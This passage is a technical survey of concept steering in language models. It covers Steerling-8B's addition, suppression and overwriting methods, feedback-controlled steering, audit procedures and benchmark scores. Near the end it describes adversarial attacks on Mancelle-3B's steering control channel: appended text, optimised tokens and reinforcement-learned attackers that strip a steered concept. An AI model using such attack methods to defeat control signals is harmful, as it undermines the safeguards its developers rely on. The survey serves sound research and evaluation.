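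These results support one of Guide Labs' arguments, that a direction computed after training depends on the procedure used to compute it. A researcher who used the wrong token would have concluded that most fears cannot be steered. The results also weaken the argument that steering needs a specially designed model, since the better procedure worked for nearly all the concepts in an ordinary model.

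Sparse autoencoders supply ready-made directions, one for each feature. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* describes the best-known example of steering with one, Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic's researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude Sonnet, and the model kept mentioning the bridge or answered as though it were the bridge.

*CorrSteer* (2025) automates the choice of which features to use from the thousands available. It correlates each feature's activation during generation with success at a task, then intervenes on the selected features to check them.

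Steerling-8B's concept directions are built in, so there is no need to search for them. Guide Labs argues that steering therefore uses a direction the model already relies on, but this is true at most in the concept layer, and the company adds the direction in earlier layers. Davarmanesh et al. and Beaglehole et al. avoid this mismatch by computing a separate direction for each layer.

### Adding a direction in Steerling-8B

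To strengthen a concept, Guide Labs divides its direction K by its length, which gives a direction e of length 1. It then adds a multiple of e to the hidden state at every masked position, after every layer from a chosen one onwards:

e = K / |K|

h → h + γe

The number γ is the steering strength. To steer with several concepts at once, Guide Labs adds their directions and rescales the sum to length 1. If two directions have equal length and are at right angles, each concept gets about 71% of the strength it would get alone. If one direction is longer, its concept is steered more strongly than the other.

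Only masked positions receive the addition, so the prompt and the words the model has already chosen stay as they are. Nguyen points out that the steering fades by itself as the model fills in a block, because it acts on all 64 positions at the start and on just one at the end. A word chosen under steering can still influence later choices, because the remaining positions have access to it.

The same strength would affect some concepts much more than others, since their directions align differently with the output head. Guide Labs therefore sets the strength for each concept separately. It computes the dot product of e with the row of every token in the vocabulary and takes the highest, called the *peak*. With τ for the largest effect it wants on any logit:

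γ = τ / peak

If the peak is 0.5 and the target is 5, the strength is 10. Adding 10e to the final hidden state would raise the best-aligned token's logit by 10 × 0.5 = 5 points and the others by less. If the other logits stayed the same, the 5-point increase would multiply that token's odds by about 148.

Because a single token sets the peak, a badly aligned direction gets too little strength. Suppose a direction has an alignment of 2.0 with one stray token and 0.2 with the words that express the concept. The strength is then 5 / 2.0 = 2.5, so the stray token gains 5 points and the relevant words gain only 0.5. Stray tokens do occur near the top. For example, the publishing concept from Steerling-8B favours "engage" along with "ISBN" and "Publisher".

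### Why the calculated effect is not the real one

The calculation assumes one addition directly before the output head. In practice, additions accumulate across layers. Steerling-8B has 32 layers, so if steering began after layer 17, the model would receive 16 additions of 10e. With no further processing, the best-aligned token would gain 80 points instead of 5.

After the last layer, the model rescales its hidden state to a standard size before the concept layer reads it, which changes this figure a great deal. For example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the model rescales every state to that length. Adding 9 units of the direction (1, 0) gives (12, 4), which becomes (4.7, 1.6) after rescaling. The steered value has risen by only 1.7, and the other has fallen by 2.4. Stronger steering therefore shrinks everything else in the hidden state, including information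 the model needs for grammar and for staying on topic.

The layers in between can also amplify an addition, turn it into something else or counteract it. The formula for γ puts thousands of concepts on a roughly common scale, but it does not predict how far any logit will move. Guide Labs does not report the starting layer or the target it uses, so readers cannot work out the actual strengths.

### Suppressing a concept

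Guide Labs combines two operations to suppress a concept. One is the same addition with a negative strength, which pushes the hidden state away from the concept. The other directly lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept's direction favours.

Plain subtraction of a concept would also raise the logits of some tokens. It changes a token's logit by −a, where a is the token's alignment with the concept's direction, so the logit rises when a is negative. In Guide Labs' example, subtracting the publishing concept lowered the logits of "ISBN" and "Publisher" but raised those of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which could then dominate the text.

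To prevent this, Guide Labs replaces negative alignments with zero before subtracting, using a function called ReLU. With s for the strength of the suppression:

logit of v → logit of v − s × max(0, alignment of v)

The table uses invented alignments and a strength of 1.

| Token | Alignment | Change with plain subtraction | Change with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
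| problem | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

The gate applies only to the operation on the logits, so the negative addition to the hidden state can still raise the score of "problem". If this addition acted once, just before the output head, with a strength of −1, it would add the same 1.5 points that the gate was meant to prevent.

The gated subtraction is also the same for every sentence, since it depends only on the concept and the token. It works like a list of discouraged words, each with its own penalty. Suppressing a concept about investing might therefore make "stock" less likely in a soup recipe. A passage that expresses the concept in unusual words would be largely unaffected. The change to the hidden state might still suppress such a passage, because it acts before the model computes how likely each token is.

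### Overwriting an activation

An analyst can also replace a concept's activation in the concept layer with a chosen value. Nguyen used this method in February to suppress a concept about landlord-tenant law, aiming to make the model continue without drawing on it. The prompt came from a tenant whose landlord would not return a deposit, and the unsteered model suggested legal action or mediation.

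Adding a direction changes the hidden state by the same amount whether or not the concept is active. Overwriting depends on the current activation, so setting an inactive concept to zero changes nothing. Overwriting also happens after all the other layers have processed the word "landlord", and they may have passed on related information through other concepts or the remainder.

The earlier example for the token "risk" shows what overwriting does to a logit. "Risk and Danger" contributed 2.0 points, another known concept −0.5, an unknown concept 1.2 and the remainder 0.3, for a total of 3.0. Setting "Risk and Danger" to zero removes 2.0 points, but the resulting logit depends on the remainder:

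| Treatment of the remainder | Remainder after the edit | Logit of "risk" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept fixed | 0.3 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Recomputed | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Left out | 0 | 0.7 | −2.3 |

Guide Labs' concept scores predict the first result. Recomputing the remainder cancels the edit. The code that the company released with the model instead omits the remainder when a user overwrites a known concept.

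This prevents the edit from cancelling, but it adds a second change unrelated to the chosen concept. Overwriting "Risk and Danger" with its existing value would lower the logit from 3.0 to 2.7. The concept scores therefore do not exactly predict the effect of an overwrite in the released code, even though the concept layer's arithmetic is exact. An analyst can correct for this by using the run with the unchanged value as the baseline. The difference between 2.7 and 0.7 is the predicted 2.0.

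If a user overwrites only unknown concepts, the edit cancels completely, because the code keeps the remainder and computes it after the edit. The model's output therefore does not change. Adding a direction in the earlier layers avoids this problem, because it changes the hidden state from which the concept layer computes all three parts.

In its software documentation, Guide Labs gives 2.0 as an example of a value that amplifies a concept and −1.0 as one that suppresses it, but doesn't specify whether these are steering strengths or new activations. If they are activations, both are outside the normal range of 0 to 1. Setting the activation of "Risk and Danger" to −1.0 with the remainder fixed would give a contribution of −2.5 and a logit of −1.5, a much stronger intervention than removing the concept.

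Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) extends overwriting from one concept to a whole pattern of concepts. The researchers recorded which concepts were active in the response "I cannot help with that" and imposed those activations on the model when it received a harmful prompt. The model then declined to help when asked how to make an explosive device from household materials.

This is closer to dictating an answer than to adjusting a concept. The activations at each position largely determine the word there, so copying them all should produce much the same sentence whatever the prompt was. A person or another program also has to make the harder decision of whether a prompt is harmful before imposing the refusal.

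### Teaching the model to respond

After the first training stage, steering failed to activate about a third of the concepts and made the text noticeably worse. Guide Labs attributes both problems to a lack of training with steering.

The design of the concept layer suggests a more specific reason why some concepts stay inactive under steering. Each known concept has one set of parameters for detecting it and another for its direction, and nothing in the first stage required the two to match. If a detector uses only the second number of a hidden state and the concept's direction is (1, 0), adding that direction will not activate the concept, however much is added. The output may still change, because the output head receives the altered hidden state. Steering may therefore bring a concept into the text even when the concept stays inactive.

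To train the response, Guide Labs needed to know which words express a concept, whereas its existing labels covered whole chunks. It used a separate dataset of about 400 million tokens with labels for individual tokens. In its illustration, a conversation about NVIDIA's share price has labels such as finance, markets and risk on some words and none on others. During training, Guide Labs masked tokens, added a concept's direction at the masked positions labelled with that concept, and used two extra losses:

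respond loss = average of −log(activation of the added concept)

express loss = average of −log(total probability of the concept's characteristic words)

The respond loss trains the concept layer to detect the addition, and falls from 4.6 to 0.1 as the concept's activation rises from 0.01 to 0.9. Guide Labs added the express loss because a concept can be active while its direction still makes filler words more likely. This loss trains the model to predict words that are unusually common in texts about the concept. It is 3.0 when those words have a total probability of 5%, and 0.7 when they have 50%.

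Guide Labs left the ordinary prediction loss on to keep the text coherent and switched off the other three losses of the first stage. The training took four phases of 90 steps, and each phase was a single pass through the dataset. Together the phases used about 1.6 billion tokens, roughly 1% of the second stage. Guide Labs ran them early in that stage, after 100 steps of ordinary training, so that the rest of the stage could build up the model's other abilities undisturbed. It stopped after four phases because both losses had levelled off.

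To test the four phases, Guide Labs ran a shorter version of the second stage, on 10 billion tokens, with and without them. With the phases, a single addition at a strength of 1 was enough to activate the target concept, and scores on the company's steering benchmark improved. The model's general abilities hardly changed. Its score rose by 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, fell by 1.6 on GSM8K and moved by at most 0.7 on three other tests. Differences this small may be due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

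The activation result is weaker evidence than the benchmark because the respond loss trained the model to produce that result. The express loss, like Mistral's token ratings, suits topics with their own vocabulary better than concepts such as sarcasm. The labels cover only known concepts, so the unknown ones got no direct training of this kind, although Guide Labs says users can steer them too.

According to Guide Labs, training added directions exactly as steering does. However, training used a fixed strength of 1, while steering strengths vary from concept to concept. Training also added a direction only where the missing word expressed the concept, so the addition always agreed with the surrounding text. Steering an answer about African wildlife towards fish adds the direction at every masked position, including those where the missing word should be "the" or "of", and the direction conflicts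 with the surrounding text. The model was not trained to reconcile the two.

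## Diagnosing, correcting and checking in a loop

The calculated strength of a steering intervention does not reliably predict what the model will write, so someone has to check the result and adjust. In a *closed loop*, the measured effect of one intervention determines the next. Guide Labs uses the term for a process in which a person traces an output, looks at similar training texts, edits a concept and checks the new answer. Elsewhere in steering research, it usually means a program that measures something while the model writes and adjusts the steering strength in response.

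### An audit from start to finish

In the June version of its technical report, Guide Labs lists four steps: split an output into concept contributions, find training texts that the model represents as similar, edit the relevant concept, and verify the change. In the abstract of the August report, Guide Labs still promises "closed-loop intervention", but the loop described there ends with the correction, and the introduction no longer lists the steps.

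Guide Labs had published an example in March, in *Alignment Without Retraining*. The company took harmful texts that Steerling-8B had written about weapons, toxic agents and self-harm, and searched the training data for similar chunks. One set of dangerous do-it-yourself instructions matched a training text about making the same device.

Matches for harmless outputs were looser. When the model proved by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational, the search returned a blog post about disproof by counterexample, which is a different method. For a story about a mathematician with a puzzle, it returned a description of a children's novel about mysteries at a school. Guide Labs concludes that behaviour can be traced to "specific training influences", but the search measures only similarity, which doesn't establish influence.

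Guide Labs proposes correcting the model by either suppressing the concepts that were active in the harmful output or imposing the concept pattern of a refusal. It demonstrates only the second method, on what it calls selected prompts, such as the explosives request described earlier.

This correction doesn't use the diagnosis. The refusal pattern would be the same whichever concepts or training texts the audit had identified as the cause. The printed examples also don't follow one case through the loop, because Guide Labs traces a harmful response to one request and corrects a harmful response to another.

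Guide Labs also ran a larger test on prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset. The share of prompts that got a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. The company doesn't state how many prompts it used or who judged the answers. With 100 prompts, the margin of error on the 29% would be about 9 percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about 3. Guide Labs attributes the fall to suppression and the refusal pattern combined in the text, but to both approaches in a caption, as if each had achieved it alone. It's therefore unclear whether suppressing the diagnosed concepts reduced harmful answers by itself.

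The 29% was also lower than the rate for a LLaMA model that Guide Labs had finetuned on 10,000 corrective examples. But the company gives no figure for LLaMA before finetuning, so the difference could come from the models rather than the methods. It also reports no results on harmless requests, which would show whether the model refuses those too. Guide Labs concedes that it has only begun to stress-test the method.

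### Steering until the concept appears

People usually choose a steering strength by trial and error. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) points out that too little strength fails to change the behaviour and too much degrades the model's performance. The right strength can also vary between prompts, or between the start and end of one answer.

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, let a program decide when to stop steering. Their method, which they call presence control, relies on whether the numbers inside the model are positive or negative. It needs no extra training and works as follows:

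1. **Set a target.** Starting from one word, such as "food", the program gathers related tokens, adds up their rows in the output head and keeps only the sign of each total.
2. **Push.** In a band of middle layers, it selects 150 to 300 numbers in the attention part whose effects on the hidden state best match the target signs. It pushes each number in the matching direction, but only up to a margin.
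3. **Sense.** After each new token, it looks at the attention part's *value states*, which hold the information that attention passes between positions. It calculates what share of a chosen set of these numbers have the signs typical of the concept.
4. **Release.** The push acts at full strength for the first six tokens. After that, it stops for good as soon as the share passes a threshold.

If the margin is 2, a number that has reached 0.5 in the right direction gets an extra 1.5, and one at 2.4 stays as it is. Nalagatla and colleagues say that not changing numbers already past the margin keeps the model from repeating the concept word. The threshold ranges from 0.50 to 0.85 depending on the model, because a value that suited one model made the others write too much about the concept.

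After the release, the loop never switches back on, even if the concept fades. The tests covered only 30 new tokens per prompt, so they don't show whether a concept would last through a long answer.

Nalagatla and colleagues tested 12 concepts on four prompts each, for a total of 48 trials per model. A language model compared each steered text with the unsteered one. A trial succeeded if the steered text referred to the concept and was at least as fluent as the unsteered text. The last three columns show the number of successes out of four trials for the easiest concept and the two hardest.

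| Model | Successes out of 48 | Food | Weapon | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 37 (77%) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 (77%) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34 (71%) | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 29 (60%) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

With so few trials, the differences between models may be due to chance. Body parts were hardest overall, because words for them appeared only when the steering was strong enough to break the sentence. The researchers used one setting per model for all 12 concepts and reported the failures instead of tuning the setting for each concept until it worked.

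Some texts were counted as successes on loose grounds. One text counted as being about fruit because it contained "the fruit of her labors", and one steered towards countries described walking out into the countryside. The success rate also includes any trials in which the unsteered text already mentioned the concept, which is quite likely for food after "Yesterday I went to the". There is no matching success rate for a constant push, so we can't tell from these figures how much the feedback contributed.

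### Does feedback help?

*Noise Out, Bias In* (2026) tests this directly in diffusion language models, the family that includes Steerling-8B. The aim was to make a model favour a chosen target over a comparator. During generation, a controller reads the probability of the target, raises the steering strength when the model resists and lowers it as the probability nears the desired level. The study also steered in the same direction and at the same places in the network with the strength set in other ways:

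| How the strength was set | Gap between target and comparator |
|---|---|
| No steering | 1.8 |
| One constant for all items | 3.5 |
| Set from a reading of the unsteered model | 4.8 |
| A constant for each item, equal to the controller's average for it | 8.4 |
| Adjusted by feedback during generation | 16.7 |

The single constant equalled the controller's average strength over all items, so the controller's advantage did not come from stronger steering overall. Giving each item its own constant accounts for less than half of that advantage, and the rest depends on changing the strength during generation. The controller also corrupted fewer outputs, 7.8% compared with 20.8% for the single constant.

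A controller's results also depend on what it measures. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen (2025) show that popular steering methods amount to *proportional* control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the current error, the difference between the target reading and the actual one. They add a term for the accumulated past error, which strengthens the correction when a small error persists, and one for how fast the error is changing, which helps prevent overshooting. They report better results than existing methods across several families of models. But when *Noise Out, Bias In* adapted this controller to work from layer to layer without reading the model's answer, the gap was only 3.1, slightly worse than with a constant.

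Feedback can find the right steering strength only if one exists. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) keeps the steered components fixed and adjusts only the strength until a reading reaches a requested value. On the task of completing the sentence about Mary and John, the method reached the target in all 24 trials, after about four readings on average. On multiple-choice humanities questions, it succeeded in 46 of 48 trials in one mode and 8 of 48 in another, and six of those eight successes were already on target before any steering.

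In robotics, the target can be a physical quantity. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. To control height, it sets the target at twice the starting height and adjusts the selected neurons according to the remaining error. According to the paper, steering with constant values often makes the robot worse at its task because they don't respond to changes in its surroundings.

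*Conditional steering* is a simpler alternative that acts only when the unwanted concept is present. *GAPS* (2026) describes an earlier method, DSAS, in which a probe's output scales the intervention, so a reading of 0.2 gives a fifth of full strength. GAPS treats each number in the hidden state separately, changing it only if it distinguishes the unwanted concept from the wanted one and its current value fits the unwanted concept better. Conditional steering could avoid a weakness of Guide Labs' suppression formula, which lowers the logits of the same words in every sentence. But it can't suppress a concept it fails to detect.

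### What counts as a check

Suppose an auditor suspects that "Risk and Danger" made the savings answer cautious. Setting the concept's activation to zero, with the remainder fixed, necessarily lowers the logit of "risk" by the concept's score. This drop confirms only the algebra, because it would occur even if the concept had the wrong name or had no effect on the advice.

Rereading the concept scores after steering is a similarly weak check. When Plant and Guo amplified "Marine Sea Life", they pointed out that the explanation panel now listed aquatic concepts. The new text about fish is better evidence. Guide Labs had trained the model to activate a concept when its direction is added, so the panel was expected to list such concepts whether or not the answer improved.

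To test the diagnosis, the auditor should decide in advance which behaviour ought to change, then suppress the concept on questions not used to choose it. The auditor also needs to suppress other concepts for comparison, since any large disturbance might change the answers. The table shows two possible results, with invented numbers for the share of cautious answers.

| Intervention | If the diagnosis is right | If any disturbance would do |
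|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Suppress "Risk and Danger" | 30% | 30% |
| Suppress random concepts | 76% | 35% |

The two cases differ only in the last row. The random concepts must be active and have contributions of similar size, because setting an inactive concept to zero changes nothing and would make the diagnosed concept look special. For the March audit, a useful control would be to impose the concept pattern of an unrelated harmless sentence, since that might also prevent many harmful answers by replacing them with something else.

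Nalagatla and colleagues used controls of this kind when they tested suppression. Reversing the signs associated with animals in Qwen 3.5-4B lowered the logits of animal words by 11.6 points on average. Reversing the same number of randomly chosen signs lowered them by 0.7, and reversing signs associated with another concept lowered them by 0.3. For the last comparison, they left out the numbers that the two concepts shared, because reversing their signs would have partly suppressed animals as well. Steerling-8B's concept directions also overlap, so a random-concept control for that model would need a similar correction.

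The effect was specific to the chosen concept in most cases, but 2 of the 20 combinations of model and concept did not respond. The researchers measured only logits and don't claim that the models can write fluently with a concept suppressed.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tests behaviour instead. It steers a small Qwen model between reading a message as a request for feedback and reading it as a request for acknowledgement only. On 60 messages that called for acknowledgement, the share of suitable replies rose from 65% without steering to 82% at half strength and 98% at full strength. The intervals for no steering and full strength did not overlap. The study used a layer only if steering towards feedback produced more offers of feedback than steering towards acknowledgement, which helps to rule out the possibility that steering merely disturbed the model in general. It also excluded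 a higher strength that made the text incoherent. The main weakness is that the study used a word list to detect offers of feedback, so it would count an offer in unusual words as mere acknowledgement.

An auditor also has to check for side effects, by testing whether the model still answers unrelated questions correctly, writes fluently and helps with harmless requests. The tests should match the intended use. Plant and Guo concluded from a single gender-neutral description of a computer scientist that one could be more confident in the chatbot's ability to support hiring. A relevant test would give the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and compare its recommendations, both with and without "Person-Role Nouns" suppressed.

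The quantity that guides the steering should not be the only measure of success. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) steers prose between calm and stormy passages, choosing among eight combinations of settings at each step. A probe scored how well each combination controlled the text, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 separately rated coherence. Probe scores were best at fairly high strengths in the middle layers, but coherence fell as the strength rose, so choosing by the probe alone would have favoured settings that made the prose less coherent.

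## How well concept steering performs in benchmarks

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares steering with other ways of changing a model's output. A single demonstration, such as the answer about African wildlife that turned to fish, cannot provide that comparison. On the benchmark, which many later studies reuse, asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than any steering method tested.

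### How AxBench works

AxBench has 500 concepts, such as terms for connections in electrical circuits and networks. They are a sample of the published labels of autoencoder features in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Methods that learn from examples get 144 examples per concept. GPT-4o mini wrote half of these to include the concept, and the model under test wrote the other half without special instructions.

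The steering test has four steps:

1. For each concept, the researchers draw ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a set of typical user requests. The requests have nothing to do with the concept.
2. The steered model answers each one at 14 different strengths, in up to 128 tokens.
3. A language model gives every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for responding to the instruction and for fluency.
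4. Five of the instructions decide which strength is best. The reported score comes from the other five.

The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of its three scores:

overall score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

The harmonic mean of the three scores is zero if any of them is zero. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33. A model that repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" instead of answering therefore gets 0 overall despite its high concept score.

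The table shows the average over two layers in each of the two models. It also shows the same methods' AUC for detecting concepts in text, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, finetuning of small edits to hidden states | 0.741 | – |
| Full finetuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA, finetuning of small added tables | 0.615 | – |
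| ReFT-r1, one direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its detection score | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For prompting, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and this instruction was added before the user's request. Prompting led only on the larger model, where it scored about 1.07 and LoReFT scored 0.77. Both scored 0.71 on the smaller model.

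How well a method detected a concept did not reliably predict how well it steered. The linear probe was among the best at detection but close to the worst at steering. Choosing autoencoder features by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor result to the feature labels, which were generated automatically and tend to describe particular words instead of broader ideas. A feature with the wrong label fails the test even if it reliably steers the model towards something else.

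### Later results on AxBench

Better labels help. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched autoencoder features to the tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their posts, such as "baseball". These features steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches from each forum and dropped features with little effect on the output. Their result therefore shows that some features steer well, whereas AxBench tests a random sample of labels. They also object that prompting has an unfair advantage, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

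Steering methods that learn from examples have improved more. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) trains the intervention on preferences between answers, and reports a much smaller gap with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further by imitating what a prompt does inside the model. They found that a prompt changes the hidden states at some tokens strongly and at others hardly at all, while most steering methods add the same amount everywhere. Their method computes a separate strength for each token:

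strength at a token = α × max(0, hidden state · w + b)

Here α is the overall strength, and training sets w, b and the direction to add. If the dot product is 3 at one token and −1 at another, and b is −1, the method adds 2α units of the direction at the first token and nothing at the second. Its reported results compare favourably with prompting on AxBench. Steerling-8B's steering, by contrast, adds the same amount at every masked position.

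Scores from different studies are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), LoRA scored 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B, against about 0.64 in the original study. That difference between two versions of LoRA is larger than many of the differences between methods. The prompting result has been more consistent. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated it on Gemma-2-9B and got 1.079, almost exactly the original score.

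### Steerling-8B's scores

Guide Labs adapted AxBench to test Steerling-8B on 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed opening for 128 tokens, and Mistral-Small-3.1-24B scored each text from 0 to 2 for the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality, meaning fluency and coherence. The combined score is again a harmonic mean, but of only these two scores, since the test didn't score instruction following. To test prompting, the company put the concept's name and description before the opening.

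| Model | Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first training stage | None | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the first training stage | Prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the first training stage | Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After the second training stage | Steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After the first stage, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but prompting had the better combined score. Guide Labs attributes this to a substantial loss of quality under steering. Compared with no intervention, however, steering lowered quality by only 0.14, while prompting raised it by 0.48, which suggests that prompting's gain explains more of the difference in quality than steering's loss. Prompting probably raises quality because a description of the concept gives the model something definite to write about, which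 a bare opening does not.

The second stage, which included the training with steering, brought the combined score to 1.148. Prompting scored 1.156, but on the earlier model, and the 10 November 2026 version of the technical report still has no prompting score for the later one. It is therefore unknown whether steering has caught up. Prompting may have improved as well, since about 4% of the second-stage data came from FLAN, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions.

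The shorter second stage that Guide Labs ran with and without the steering phases shows how much they contributed:

| Shorter second stage | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without steering phases | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| With steering phases | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |

Most of the gain was in quality, so the steering phases mainly taught the model to write better while being steered. About 40% of the improvement over the first-stage score of 1.020 came without any steering phases. The short run scored 1.189, higher than the full second stage at 1.148. The long ordinary training after the phases may have weakened their effect, or the difference may be due to the two runs' different data mixtures.

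Chance is another possible explanation. Guide Labs gives no margins of error, but if each concept had one text and scores typically varied by 0.8 points, an average over 72 concepts would have a margin of about 0.18 points. All the differences in combined score discussed here are smaller than that.

### Averaging before or after combining

The combined scores in both tables have a further weakness. Guide Labs first averaged the concept scores and the quality scores over all texts, and then took the harmonic mean of the two averages. This can hide texts that fail. Suppose one text is full of the concept but unreadable, and another is well written but ignores the concept:

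| Text | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Off topic | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The harmonic mean of the two averages is 1, even though neither text is useful. AxBench instead scores each text separately and then averages the scores, which gives 0. Its method can never give a higher result than taking the harmonic mean of the averages.

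Guide Labs also reports the stricter figure for steering, but not for prompting. Steering's figure rose from 0.843 after the first stage to 0.963 after the second. Prompting averaged 0.908 and 1.588, so if every text got whole-number scores, its stricter figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.13. Even for the earlier model, it cannot be determined from the published numbers whether prompting or steering more often produced a text that was both on topic and readable.

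### Training a model with a control channel

Steerling-8B learned to respond to steering during four short training phases. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Mancelle-3B to respond to concepts throughout its pretraining, a method they call *conditional pretraining*.

An ordinary model has to infer from the text so far what kind of text it is writing. In their example, the training data come from Wikipedia and Reddit. With f for the source:

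P(next word | text so far) = Σ_f P(next word | text so far, f) × P(f | text so far)

Suppose a word has a probability of 10% in Wikipedia's style and 1% in Reddit's. If the text so far makes Wikipedia's style 90% likely and Reddit's 10%, the word's probability is 9.1%. A few sentences in Reddit's style might cut the 90% to 20%, and the word's probability would fall to 2.8%. Anyone who can add text to the prompt can cause this shift. If the model instead receives "Wikipedia" through a separate channel, the word's probability no longer depends on how likely the text makes each style, so added sentences can't change it in this way.

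Mancelle-3B's channel carries 844 concepts instead of two sources:

1. **Label the text.** The researchers cut web documents into segments and ran each one through Gemma-3-4B and a sparse autoencoder. After discarding poor features and grouping similar ones, they had 844 groups covering 7,208 features.
2. **Make the text less predictable.** At 15% of the boundaries between segments, they swapped in a continuation from elsewhere. The earlier text is then a poor guide to the next segment, so the model has to rely on the labels.
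3. **Train with the labels.** For each segment, one half of the network, the encoder, reads a list of some concepts that are present and some that are absent. The other half, the decoder, uses the result to predict the text. Information flows only from the encoder to the decoder, so nothing in the text can rewrite the control signal.
4. **Predict the next labels.** The model also learns to predict which concepts the next segment will contain. It can then write without outside control, using its own predictions.

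The researchers steer the model by blending those predictions with a pattern for the desired concept. They compute the pattern from AxBench's training examples or, in a version that needs fewer resources, from a one-sentence description.

The test used 100 AxBench concepts held out of every stage of training, with ten instructions per concept and GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. The closest comparison was Pythia-2.8B, an older model of similar size, finetuned on the same ordinary conversations. The test also included Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which had seen more than 20 times as much training text. The table shows each method at the steering strength that gave its highest concept score.

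| Model | Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel, from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | Control channel, from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Difference in means | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LoRA | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompting, after training on steered answers | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
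| Qwen2.5-3B | Prompting | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Prompting | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 |

On Pythia, the control channel clearly beat the usual steering methods. Steering with the difference in means reached a similar concept score only by making the text incoherent. On the two stronger models, the channel had a higher concept score than prompting, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the channel's answers were less fluent.

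The most awkward comparison for Mancelle-3B is with a Pythia model that Castillo and colleagues finetuned further on about 361,000 conversations with steered answers, stating the concept in the prompt. The Pythia model beat Mancelle-3B in all three columns without any special pretraining. They point out that the Pythia model, unlike Mancelle-3B, got its instructions in the same form in training and in the test. But finetuning a model to obey such prompts looks like the easier option for someone who only wants a concept to appear in an answer.

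The argument for the control channel is that it resists attack. For each of 50 concepts, the researchers tried to remove the concept from the answer by appending text to the user's instruction. When a language model searched for the most effective wording, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its concept score, the specially finetuned Pythia kept 85%, and ordinary prompting kept 26% on Qwen and 19% on SmolLM3. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning defeated the steering for 2 of the 37 concepts that Mancelle-3B had steered successfully, and for 21 of the finetuned Pythia's 47.

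The gap was widest when the attacker had access to the model's internals and could append made-up tokens optimised for the attack, which reduced Mancelle-3B's concept score to 1.06 and the finetuned Pythia's to 0.56. The protection covers only the text input. Attacks that directly changed Mancelle-3B's internal values weakened its steering about as much as they weakened ordinary steering.

A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the design is responsible. It compared a 412-million-parameter version with an ordinary 399-million-parameter model trained on the same documents. After the attacks through the input, the 412-million-parameter version had concept scores of 1.25 to 1.50, compared with at most 0.83 for the ordinary model.

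Conditional pretraining also has drawbacks. Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, against 38.6% for the finetuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower score to repeating the same 54 billion tokens almost ten times. They repeated the tokens partly because labelling enough text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining itself.

### What the scores measure

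A high score on these tests mostly means that the text is fluent and mentions the topic. Under Guide Labs' scoring rules, a text gets full marks for the concept if it contains several explicit details that match the concept's description. An answer steered towards "Risk and Danger" could therefore get full marks for the concept while giving bad financial advice. AxBench also scores whether the answer responds to the instruction, but not whether it is correct.

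The tests work poorly for some concepts. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) excluded punctuation and words like "the" from its human study because text successfully steered towards them looks the same as damaged text.

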